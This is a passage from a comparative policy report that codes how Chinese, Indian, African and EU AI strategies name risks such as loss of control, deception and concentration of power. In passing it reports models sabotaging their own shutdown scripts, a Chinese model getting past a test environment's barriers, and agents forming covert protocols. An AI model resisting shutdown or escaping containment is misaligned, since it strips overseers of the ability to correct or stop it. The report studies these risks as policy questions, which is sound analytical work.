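| Place in the list | Ethical risks of applications | Derivative risks, a new category for wider effects on society | Inherent risks of models |
| Timing | Future | Future, after a sudden leap | Already reported |
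| Measures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Final human decision, circuit breakers, regular testing | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response |

The passage in the third version describes present defects, while the earlier ones described a possible future. The committee still lists the older scenario, AI escaping human control (脱离人类控制), as a possible derivative risk. In the preface, it adds that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement and that people should watch whether the technology outruns their ability to foresee and control it.

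The committee commits itself to innovation in all three frameworks. In the third, it calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) while also asking for agreed principles on catastrophic risks. A coder would record both net-benefit framing and loss of control in the same document.

### Several meanings of one word

The usual Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, is no more reliable as a keyword than the English. In the second framework, the committee uses it for loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That passage is about misuse, because the danger is that terrorists learn from a model how to build a weapon. In the third, the committee also uses the term for a single warehouse robot that malfunctions and sets off a chain of accidents.

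The Tsinghua glossary found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing, so it proposed that control is lost when a system fails to operate according to human objectives, or when people can no longer effectively oversee it and intervene. The second half is close to the definition used here, but the first is much wider because it would include a chatbot that gave bad advice, even if its operator could switch it off at once. Counts of Chinese texts that name this risk will therefore depend heavily on which half a coder applies.

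### Rules for AI agents

The frameworks are advisory, but other Chinese bodies have begun to turn parts of them into instructions and tests. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to Reuters, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over autonomous decisions. The agencies name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and system vulnerabilities. In that list the phrase could mean an ordinary failure, so anyone coding the guidelines would want to read the full passage before recording it as a loss-of-control risk.

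TC260's 90-page research report on agents had a similar emphasis. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* counts 11 threats in the report, mostly near-term ones such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. The report's limits on how far agents may act alone, and its mechanisms for people to step in, also suggest some worry about control. The committee's September 2025 emergency response guidelines did not explicitly address risks from the most advanced AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

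Testing has moved further towards the four risks. In February 2026, CAICT added a category to its safety benchmark that covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. So Chinese state bodies were testing for deception seven months before TC260 listed it as a risk.

### What officials said in 2026

By 2026 China's leaders were themselves talking about loss of control. In June, Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could end up "losing control" of AI if governments were slow to regulate, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control". Reuters adds that in August the foreign ministry's Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

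In September, officials spoke of control mostly in connection with American technology. The day before TC260 released its third framework, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. That fear concerns foreigners' use of AI, so it belongs under cyberattacks. Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed Anthropic's calls for slower development as a "Cold War" tactic. Control is also a problem with Chinese models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

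China and the United States discussed AI several times during the year. Xi and Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must stay in control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little more had followed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported later that month that the two countries had started a dialogue on AI.

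In its account of the September summit, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US and Chinese accounts differed. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

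The Chinese wording matches Xi's July speech and the principle in the frameworks. It endorses human control without naming a danger, so under the rules used here it is a near miss, as is Bessent's version. A coder reading only the diplomatic statements would not learn that a Chinese committee had written about models that disable their own shutdown scripts.

### Competing explanations

Observers explain the Chinese texts on loss of control in three ways, and more than one may be right.

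The simplest explanation is that officials and their advisers are worried about the technology. The third framework supports this, since its examples of sabotaged shutdown scripts are more detailed than a government would need merely to sound responsible. Zheng's access to the Politburo also supports it. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle in the second framework is meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival.

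A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind about it.

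Another explanation is that the Party is mainly concerned with its own control of information and society. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs secondary. The first framework also lists threats to "ideological security" and "cognitive warfare" among the risks. A Chinese text about keeping AI "under control" may therefore be about censorship. The concern about runaway AI can still be sincere. As Sheehan and Singer put it, AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too, which gives the Party an extra reason to fear it.

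The remaining explanation is that the frameworks help China position itself abroad. TC260 published official English translations of the first two frameworks and presented the frameworks as putting China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. China also has a body to represent it in international discussions of AI safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as the work of leading Chinese experts. In the Hürriyet article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China has little willingness to make and keep robust international commitments.

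Sheehan and Singer conclude that the second framework's purpose is mainly domestic rather than diplomatic. The CAC released it during China's own cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. The third came out at the same event, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Diplomacy also does not explain why CAICT would test models for deception. The evidence suggests a real concern about loss of control, but one that ranks below development and control of content.

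The most useful evidence on whether that ranking is right would be which parts of the frameworks become binding. TC260 drafted a plan for standards within four months of the first framework, and by October 2025 the standards in force included ones on labelling AI-generated content. Labels help readers spot fakes, but they also help censors trace who made what. A mandatory test for deception or resistance to shutdown, with the power to hold back a model that failed, would be much harder to explain as censorship or diplomacy.

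How regulators treat Chinese models would be just as informative. If they respond to the next escape by a Chinese model as seriously as Chen responded to American ones, the concern is probably about AI itself. If they cite only foreign cases, rivalry is the better explanation. Texts that exist only in Chinese would also help, because warnings meant to position China abroad should be stronger in English than in what officials and companies at home read. The English version of the first framework describes AI trying to "seize" control, which is weak evidence of such positioning, though loose translation explains the wording equally well.

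An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) says that Beijing used its talks with Washington under Biden mainly to gather information, and often sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise. She would take the presence of technical experts as a sign that the talks were real. This test is reasonable but not decisive, since experts can also gather information, and can probably do it better than officials without technical expertise.

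## India: innovation over restraint, with loss of control on the list

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) contain a principle called "Innovation over Restraint" and, twelve pages later, a list of six risks that includes loss of control. China covers these subjects in separate documents, with the State Council promoting AI in its plans and a standards committee writing about loss of control. Some of the Indian government's own summaries omit loss of control, so whether a researcher finds it depends on which version they read.

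The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the guidelines on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had worked on them since July. The guidelines are not binding, and they are a governance report rather than a national strategy. India's closest equivalent to a strategy is a 2018 discussion paper by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

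### A tie-breaker in favour of innovation

The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report for the Reserve Bank of India on AI in finance. Under the third, innovation should aim to maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm, and "all other things being equal" it should take priority over "cautionary restraint".

Read literally, the principle is a tie-breaker. If a licence and a voluntary code would protect patients equally well, a health regulator should choose the code. But if the licence would prevent deaths that the code would not, other things are not equal and the principle does not apply. Its wording is therefore compatible with strict rules against loss of control.

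The committee leans further towards innovation in its advice to regulators. It recommends that they avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless these are necessary, and that they deal first with risks that cause "real and present harm" or endanger people's lives, jobs or welfare. A regulator could treat runaway AI as a threat to life, but one with a small staff will probably start with harms that people already complain about.

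An episode in March 2024 helps to explain India's reluctance to regulate AI. The government told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew the instruction after sharp criticism (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024). For their Carnegie India paper, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, and found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for the time being.

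The guidelines frame AI as a net benefit, although in the introduction the committee calls it "neither inherently beneficial nor harmful" and compares it with nuclear energy. In the preface, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, presents AI as a "force multiplier" for making India a developed country by 2047, and the committee's primary goal for now is to use it for growth and competitiveness. The guidelines still list loss of control as a risk, so India is a counterexample to the idea that optimists leave it out.

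### What the committee means by loss of control

The six risks are malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks (such as disruption from market concentration or geopolitical instability), loss of control, and threats to national security. Loss of control has the shortest entry and is the only one without an example. The committee writes only that it "could disrupt public order and safety".

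In a short passage five pages later, the committee says that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict, which creates the risk of losing control. It says people should therefore be able to review or override a system's outputs at critical decision points, before those outputs cause harm. Where software acts too fast for anyone to step in, as in high-speed trading, the committee suggests circuit breakers, automated checks and built-in limits. In critical sectors it also wants regular testing, audit trails and reporting.

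These precautions are sensible for a trading program or a power grid, but they work only if people can override the system. The passage doesn't mention AI that resists its operators, so on its own it would not quite count as naming that risk.

A coder could fairly record loss of control as named, with a note that the case is borderline, based on an earlier passage about AI agents. There the committee warns that advanced systems may create "covert protocols" or work together in ways that spread disinformation and "cause disruptive loss of control". Systems that coordinate in secret would be much harder to override than a trading program. The passage also comes close to naming deception by AI, since covert protocols hide something, but the committee does not describe systems that mislead their developers or overseers.

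The endnotes help to explain why the main passage is so mild. The committee cites Mohanty and Sahu for its list of risks, and Mohanty was himself a committee member. He and Sahu had started with 13 risks, including loss of control and superintelligence, which they described as AI that surpasses human intelligence and may have goals that diverge from humanity's interests. They then picked the five categories most relevant to regulators, which included loss of control but not superintelligence. They argued that long-term risks, such as threats to humanity's existence, may not warrant immediate regulation.

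Their source for loss of control is a New York Times report on a Spanish case, in which an algorithm used by police assessed a woman as safe and her husband then killed her. The tool was wrong, but the police could still switch it off. The risk on the government's list therefore began as a warning about weak human oversight, after the scenario of AI with goals of its own had dropped out. The committee restored part of that scenario by including covert protocols, and it also cites a RAND report on emergency responses to loss-of-control incidents.

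### A requirement without an owner

The committee recommends that India "require human oversight and other safeguards" against loss of control, especially in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure. Of its six recommendations on risk mitigation, only this one starts with "require". Others start with softer verbs such as "encourage" and "guide".

Yet the committee does not say who should impose the requirement or by when. Its action plan has short-, medium- and long-term tasks, but human oversight is not among them. The new AI Safety Institute is to promote tools for reducing bias, testing fairness and explaining decisions, but the committee gives it no specific task on loss of control.

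Existing Indian law does not obviously cover loss of control. The committee argues against a separate AI law because existing laws cover many of the risks, and a table in an annex matches seven harms to statutes. Biased hiring software, for example, could breach any of four statutes, including one that protects the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, communities with a long history of exclusion. Loss of control is not among the seven harms, though the committee calls the table illustrative. Sector regulators such as the central bank may have the power to demand oversight, but the guidelines do not oblige them to use it.

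Even the key safeguard, "human in the loop", is vague. The committee's glossary defines it as human expertise that improves a system's performance and reliability, and does not include the power to stop the system.

India's future assessment of AI risks will also depend partly on how it defines an AI incident. The committee wants a risk framework based on evidence of real harm, which a national database of AI incidents would supply. The main text uses the OECD's definition, under which an incident has to lead to a specific harm, but the glossary also counts unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. A model that sabotaged its own shutdown during a test would therefore count only under the glossary's definition. If India adopts the OECD's, its database may hold no evidence on loss of control until a serious accident happens.

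### How the list shrinks

The table shows which risks each version of the list includes, starting with the five categories that Mohanty and Sahu recommended in 2024.

| Risk | Mohanty and Sahu, 2024 | Guidelines, main list | Guidelines, ten-point overview | Statement to parliament, December 2025 | Government summary, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
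| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| National security | Under other categories | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Loss of control first drops off the list within the guidelines themselves. Near the front, the committee sums up India's approach in ten points, one of which repeats the main list of risks in the same order but leaves out loss of control. The committee may have overlooked it, or may have wanted to keep an alarming phrase out of the pages that most people read. Sood's preface has a shorter list (deepfakes, misinformation, biased algorithms and threats to national security), which also omits loss of control.

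Parliament received an even shorter list of risks. On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, told the upper house that the risks of AI included bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency. Four of the five are versions of unfair treatment, though he presented them as only "some" of the risks. The Press Information Bureau published his answer as *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Despite the title, he confirmed in the answer that the guidelines create no independent audits or new oversight bodies. The answer did not mention that the government's own committee wanted mandatory human oversight to prevent loss of control.

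Loss of control reappears in the government's summary for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The summary lists all six risks and mentions "mandating" human oversight against loss of control. It omits the covert protocols, so a coder who read only this summary would find the phrase and the remedy but no description of the danger. In the key takeaways, the government also reported that the guidelines put innovation before restraint, but it left out the condition "all other things being equal", which turned a tie-breaker into a general preference.

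According to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), Sood summed up the spirit of the framework as "Do No Harm". People who followed the launch on the news may therefore have thought that India was putting restraint ahead of innovation.

### The earlier texts

NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treated unpredictability as an attraction. NITI Aayog's staff wrote that deep neural networks gave AI "the ability to do the unexpected", which ordinary programs lacked. By 2025, the committee was worried about control because of this same unpredictability.

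The 2018 strategy clearly names bias and privacy as risks and proposes measures for both. NITI Aayog warned that data could contain biases that had grown stronger over time. Because human decisions are also biased, it said, handing some of them to algorithms might reduce discrimination, but it wanted much higher standards for machines. On privacy, it worried about companies collecting data without proper consent and using it to profile people. It called for a data protection law, rules for each sector and a public awareness campaign in several languages. It also listed privacy and security among five barriers to the spread of AI, so it treated privacy as both a right to protect and an obstacle to adoption.

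The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence defines superintelligence in a technical primer and reports that most experts thought general AI was "a long way off", but its ethics chapter and list of government actions do not treat either as a danger. It does propose that research centres set up ethics councils to define good practice along the lines of OpenAI's charter, which is mainly about making AGI safe. On liability, it suggests that courts hear claims only for actual harm, not for fear of future damage. That is a reasonable rule for lawsuits, but it gives developers no reason to prevent a disaster that has not happened yet.

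NITI Aayog followed this in 2021 with *Towards Responsible AI for All*, a paper on ethical principles. According to OpenGov Asia, it dealt with "narrow AI", systems built for specific tasks. A paper with that scope has little reason to discuss AI that escapes human control, so leaving it out would not be an oversight.

The draft of the 2025 guidelines is harder to judge because the accounts cited here are summaries. Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* traces it to a subcommittee that MeitY set up in November 2023, and the ministry published it for comment in January 2025. The subcommittee analyzed gaps in existing rules on deepfakes and other malicious content, cybersecurity, intellectual property, and bias and discrimination, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY invites public comments on AI Governance Guidelines*. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists privacy,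 security and robustness among the subcommittee's principles. Loss of control is not among the four gaps, but a summary can omit a risk that the main text names, as the final guidelines show.

The government received more than 2,500 comments on the draft. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes the published guidelines as a "significantly changed revision". Loss of control may therefore have entered the text during 2025, but only a comparison of the two full documents would show whether it did.

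### Coding the full text

For the full guidelines and the chapters of the 2018 strategy on ethics and government action, the codes are as follows.

| Risk | Strategy, 2018 | Guidelines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes, with measures | Yes, with measures |
| Privacy | Yes, with measures | Yes, with measures |
| Loss of control | No | Yes (borderline), with measures |
| Deception by AI | No | Near miss: covert protocols |
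| Autonomous replication | No | No |
| Concentration of power | Narrower sense: companies' hoards of data | Narrower sense: market concentration and foreign dependence |

India's position on concentration of power resembles Britain's. In his foreword to the guidelines, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, regrets that a few global players hold most of the computing power, data and models. The government is responding by offering more than 38,000 subsidised AI chips and supporting four start-ups building Indian models. This would make India less dependent on foreign firms, but it does not address the power that AI might give to Indian firms or officials.

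A count of the risks named in national strategies should use each country's main text and record summaries separately, because database summaries can leave out concerns. For example, the OECD's entry for India's 2018 *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* lists only ethics, bias and privacy as concerns and omits the strategy's passage on hoards of data.

Summaries leave out some risks more often than others. Bias appears in all four versions of India's risk list from November 2025 onwards (the main list, the overview, the statement to parliament and the February summary), but loss of control appears in only two. If other governments summarise their strategies in the same way, a count based on summaries would overstate how much more often strategies name familiar risks than those of advanced AI.

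## African strategies: development first, near-term risks second

African governments, like India's, value AI mainly for development, but they write much less about losing control of it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, by Iluobe and Selvan, is the study closest to this report's question. It examines the AI frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union (AU), and finds a strong emphasis on development in all 14 but much less consistent attention to safety. The AU and Kenyan texts mostly fit this pattern, but a Nigerian draft lists the concentration of power, misaligned goals and existential risks.

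### Near-term and structural risks

Iluobe and Selvan call the risks of AI systems already in use "proximate". These include disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. In Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped to inflame ethnic tensions. National regulators can handle some proximate risks alone. "Structural" risks take longer to develop, cross borders and need international coordination. Examples are a few states or companies gaining power through AI, weaker democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

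By these definitions, bias and privacy are proximate risks, while concentration of power and loss of control are structural. Iluobe and Selvan do not discuss deception by AI or autonomous replication. Their definition of structural risks includes misaligned AI, but their mapping to the MIT repository leaves it out, because they link structural risks to the part on centralisation of power and governance failure and not to the part on the safety of AI systems.

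They studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026 and, as a separate set, the 14 strategies and policy frameworks. They read every document in full. They had considered topic modelling, the method Papyshev and Yarime used, and software that learns to sort texts from labelled examples, but rejected both because the texts were too few and too varied in genre, length and language for stable results.

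They graded each framework on four dimensions:

- **Tone:** enthusiastic (AI as opportunity), instrumental (AI as a development tool that needs managing) or cautious (AI as something to restrain).
- **Development emphasis:** how far the government presents AI as a driver of economic change and better public services.
- **Safety and risk:** how prominent governance and risk are.
- **Framework depth:** how specific the government is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

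All 14 frameworks rate high on development emphasis, and all but Mauritania's rate "substantive" on depth. The table shows the other two dimensions and the separate safety grade for each government's speeches.

| Framework | Tone | Safety in the framework | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
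| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | No speeches |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | No speeches |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | No speeches |
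| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | No speeches |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low |

Attention to safety is high in two frameworks, medium-high in five, medium in one and low in six. Three of the four enthusiastic texts are among the six low ones, which is relevant to whether optimism crowds out attention to risk. Ten governments and bodies have scores for both their framework and their speeches. Four score higher in their framework, and only South Africa scores lower. This fits Iluobe and Selvan's warning that strategies often include aspirations that a government cannot soon carry out.

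Governments mostly name disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs as risks. Iluobe and Selvan report that concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology and the risks of frontier systems receive little attention.

### What the grades can't show

The main weakness is that "safety" covers ethics and governance in general, much like the safety codes of Faveri and Bhasin. The method section distinguishes proximate from structural engagement, but the published table combines them into one grade, so it cannot show which governments name structural risks.

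Iluobe and Selvan also report no measure of agreement between coders and quote no passages to support their grades, so a reader who doubts a grade has to reread the whole framework. Some details conflict. They count twelve countries in the introduction but list thirteen in the method section. They grade Ethiopia's framework medium-high on safety in the table, but in the text they group the country with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as focused on adoption. That grouping matches Ethiopia's speeches better than its strategy. They write in the findings that structural risks get little attention, but in the conclusion that these risks seemingly get none.

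The sample doesn't cover the whole continent either. Kenya was the 16th African country to publish a strategy, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The study leaves out Algeria and Mauritius, among others, although Mauritius published Africa's first strategy in 2018.

### The African Union: safety as security

The African Union wants member states to align their national strategies with its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The continental strategy lists bias, threats to privacy, lost jobs, the erosion of indigenous knowledge, and AI's use of energy and water among the main risks. Its proposals include contests that reward people for finding biases, public registers of the AI systems in use, and stronger data protection.

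The AU defines safe and secure AI as systems that malicious outsiders cannot break into, that do not leak data, and whose breaches are found and contained quickly. This definition is about attackers, so it would not cover a system that resisted its own operators. The AU took its list of generative AI threats (digital crime, harm to political systems and physical security) from a British government paper.

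Two other passages come closer to covering loss of control. The AU cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to keep AI under human control and make this a human rights principle. The AU also wants the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". Neither passage describes what might go wrong. The British white paper of 2023 attributed existential risk to AGI, which was enough for a borderline code, but the AU's phrase could equally refer to AI-assisted weapons, so it is a near miss.

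The African Union proposes a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build new, large-scale systems. The board could in principle stop a dangerous project, but the companies that build the most advanced models are outside Africa and would not need to apply.

### Data colonialism and platform power

Of the risks from advanced AI, African governments come closest to naming concentration of power, though they usually describe it in other terms. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists eight concerns of Kenyan citizens. Under one of these, data sovereignty and privacy, it reports widespread worry about "data colonialism and extractive practices by big tech companies". Data colonialism is the idea that foreign firms take people's data and keep the profits, much as colonial powers did with raw materials.

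People the Kenyan government interviewed for the strategy also complained that big technology companies had "disproportionate influence" and cornered opportunities at the expense of smaller firms. They said many Kenyans who work in AI are stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation, which means labelling the examples that models learn from. The AU similarly complains that a handful of companies now have most of the data on Africa's population. It also warns that AI from outside the continent may undermine national sovereignty and civil liberties.

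These passages are best coded as market concentration and foreign dependence, the narrower senses of the risk. The Kenyan passages describe lost profits and opportunities, not a power that nobody can contest, and the government's answer is to make Kenya a producer of AI. Britain wanted a stake for much the same reason, but the Kenyan government is describing the effects of not having one. A generous coder might still argue that the word "colonialism" implies lasting domination.

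Iluobe and Selvan cite Kenya's passages on data colonialism and platform power as evidence of attention to proximate risks. But their definition of structural risks includes the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few corporations. Their finding that structural risks are nearly absent depends partly on how they classified these passages. If narrower forms of concentrated power count, both the AU and Kenya name at least one.

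The Kenyan text has another misleading use of "control". The government wants local AI partly to keep "control over how these technologies impact the society and economy", meaning national control over foreign products rather than control over how AI systems behave.

### Nigeria's list of 25 risks

Among African strategies, Nigeria's most clearly names structural risks. The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*, a draft from August 2024, sorts 25 risks under four headings: economic, ethical, societal and the AI model itself. The list includes "Concentration of Power", "Goal alignment risk", "Value alignment risk" and "Existential Risks", as well as being unable to quantify the return on investment.

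The chapter does not explain any of these labels. The ministry drew on lists by the consultancies PwC, KPMG and McKinsey and on a World Economic Forum survey, and PwC's examples of ethical risks include goal misalignment. Loss of control can reasonably count as a borderline case, as in the British white paper, because alignment risk and existential risk together suggest AI that pursues its own goals. A strict coder who required a description would record nothing.

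Concentration of power is also a borderline case. In the introduction, the ministry predicts that the leading nations in AI "will rule the emerging world" and that a "perhaps impenetrable hierarchy" may leave others behind. This comes close to describing lasting control by a few states. The ministry treats it as a reason to compete, as American officials do, though Nigeria starts from a much weaker position.

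The draft then narrows its focus. A second table sets out six risks with their likelihood, impact and remedies:

- a funding shortfall
- a lack of skilled workers
- ethical concerns
- data breaches
- slow adoption by companies
- rapid technological change

Most of these are threats to the strategy's success, not harms that AI might cause. Bias and privacy violations come under ethical concerns, the only entry rated "extreme", but the ministry describes the risk as public distrust of AI. It proposes ethical principles, clear regulation and campaigns to build trust. The second table leaves out power concentration, alignment and existential risks, so it lists no remedies for them.

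Nigeria published the final strategy on 19 September 2025 as a "living document", according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The OECD's summary says the government plans a risk management framework for economic, ethical, societal and technical risks, which nearly match the draft's four headings. Whether the final strategy also kept the draft's individual risk labels still needs checking. Buza and Taha (2026) add that the strategy draws on the American AI Risk Management Framework, which the Trump administration wants to revise, and that Nigeria still has no separate AI law.

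The next table covers the whole AU strategy, Kenya's list of eight concerns, and the introduction and risk chapter of Nigeria's draft. The Kenyan column therefore shows only the concerns on that list, not the government's measures.

| Risk | African Union, 2024 | Kenya's list of concerns, 2025 | Nigeria's draft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes, with measures | Yes | Yes, with measures |
| Privacy | Yes, with measures | Yes | Yes, with measures |
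| Loss of control | Near miss: human control, unexplained existential risks | Not listed | Yes (borderline), no remedy |
| Deception by AI | Near miss: deepfakes | Not listed | Near miss: misinformation |
| Autonomous replication | No | Not listed | Not listed |
| Concentration of power | Narrower sense: foreign influence, companies' data | Narrower sense: data colonialism | Yes (borderline), no remedy |

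### Sound priorities or a blind spot?

The simplest defence of these strategies is that poorer countries have more urgent problems. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa should not discuss AI while many people lack electricity. According to the AU, power cuts are common in most African countries, and the continent's data centres meet only about a tenth of its demand. Nigeria's draft strategy puts the country's research spending at about 0.2 per cent of GDP, against a global average of 2.2 per cent. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, considers delay the greater danger: "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

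I think a better defence is that African governments have little influence over frontier models. Kenya's strategy notes that in 2023 American institutions produced 61 of the world's top AI models, the European Union 21 and China 15. A regulator in Nairobi can stop a bank from using a biased credit tool but cannot make a Californian company test its models for deception. It makes sense for a small staff to work on problems like biased lending, which it can do something about.

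Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this argument but object that the most important risks for Africa are not distant, because disinformation, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs are already present and dependence on foreign technology is growing. This is a good argument against putting off safety altogether. It gives less reason to address loss of control, because African governments already name most of these harms.

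They also argue that the optimism comes not only from scarcity but also from large technology firms' influence over which issues governments treat as priorities. Nigeria offers some evidence. The final version of the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists 151 contributors, 22 of whom worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft, Huawei or Amazon. The 2024 draft also cites as a guide a report by Google, which sells cloud computing, and that report recommends that governments fully adopt "cloud-first" policies. But the list of contributors shows only that these firms had access, not that they influenced the strategy, and the ministry's draft did name concentration of power as a risk.

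Their most persuasive reply is that a government that waits may come to depend on foreign rules as well as foreign models. Once a country has chosen its infrastructure, suppliers and standards, changing them is expensive. A small group of mostly rich countries is writing the international rules, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Safety tests designed elsewhere also work less reliably in African settings, where languages and infrastructure differ.

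Limited resources are a good reason for having few measures against loss of control, but not for failing to name it. The British and American plans of 2025 also left it out, even though both countries can afford to test advanced models. The risk matters to countries that import AI too, because if a foreign model running their hospitals proved unsafe, they would depend on the developer to fix or withdraw it. The AU already recommends standards for the AI systems that governments buy, to make them fair and inclusive. Requiring suppliers to show how a customer can shut a system down would cost far less than a national testing institute.

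## The European Union, the AI summits and the international expert reports

In May 2024 ministers from Britain, the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria signed a statement in Seoul warning of AI systems that might evade human oversight, deceive people and copy themselves without permission. None of the five governments repeated the warning about self-copying AI in the plan or list of risks it published afterwards.

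The European Union also signed. Its executive, the European Commission, leaves loss of control out of its AI strategies but supervises rules that require developers to test for it.

### Two European plans for growth

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) aims to make the EU a leader in AI through computing power, data, adoption, skills and easier compliance with the law. It proposes up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced processors, and a fund to raise €20 billion for them. The Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) "matching human capabilities". The plan mentions AGI twice, both times as something Europe should help to build. The British strategy of 2021 had called AGI a long-term risk.

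The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) followed in October, with about €1 billion for 11 areas from healthcare to farming. It asks companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve. It describes agents that "independently make decisions and take actions", but the only worry about control it mentions is that some farmers hesitate to use AI because of a "fear to lose control over decision-making", which it lists as an obstacle to adoption.

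Both texts cover concentration of power only in its narrower senses. The April action plan raises concerns about relying on data centres outside the EU, and the October Apply AI Strategy warns that foreign suppliers could use Europe's dependence as a weapon. Both also give little space to the familiar risks. The action plan mentions bias once, in a passage on health data, and the Apply AI Strategy mentions data privacy in a footnote about tourism.

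Both documents could have mentioned loss of control in their sections on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but neither does. The omission probably reflects a division of labour like China's, because officials refer to the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator, as the body that deals with safety. But the Commission also asks member states to align their national strategies with the Apply AI Strategy's approach, which leaves out loss of control, deception and replication.

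### What the law names

The EU published the AI Act in July 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, including "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception". That ban is aimed at products that trick the public, not at models that mislead the people who test them.

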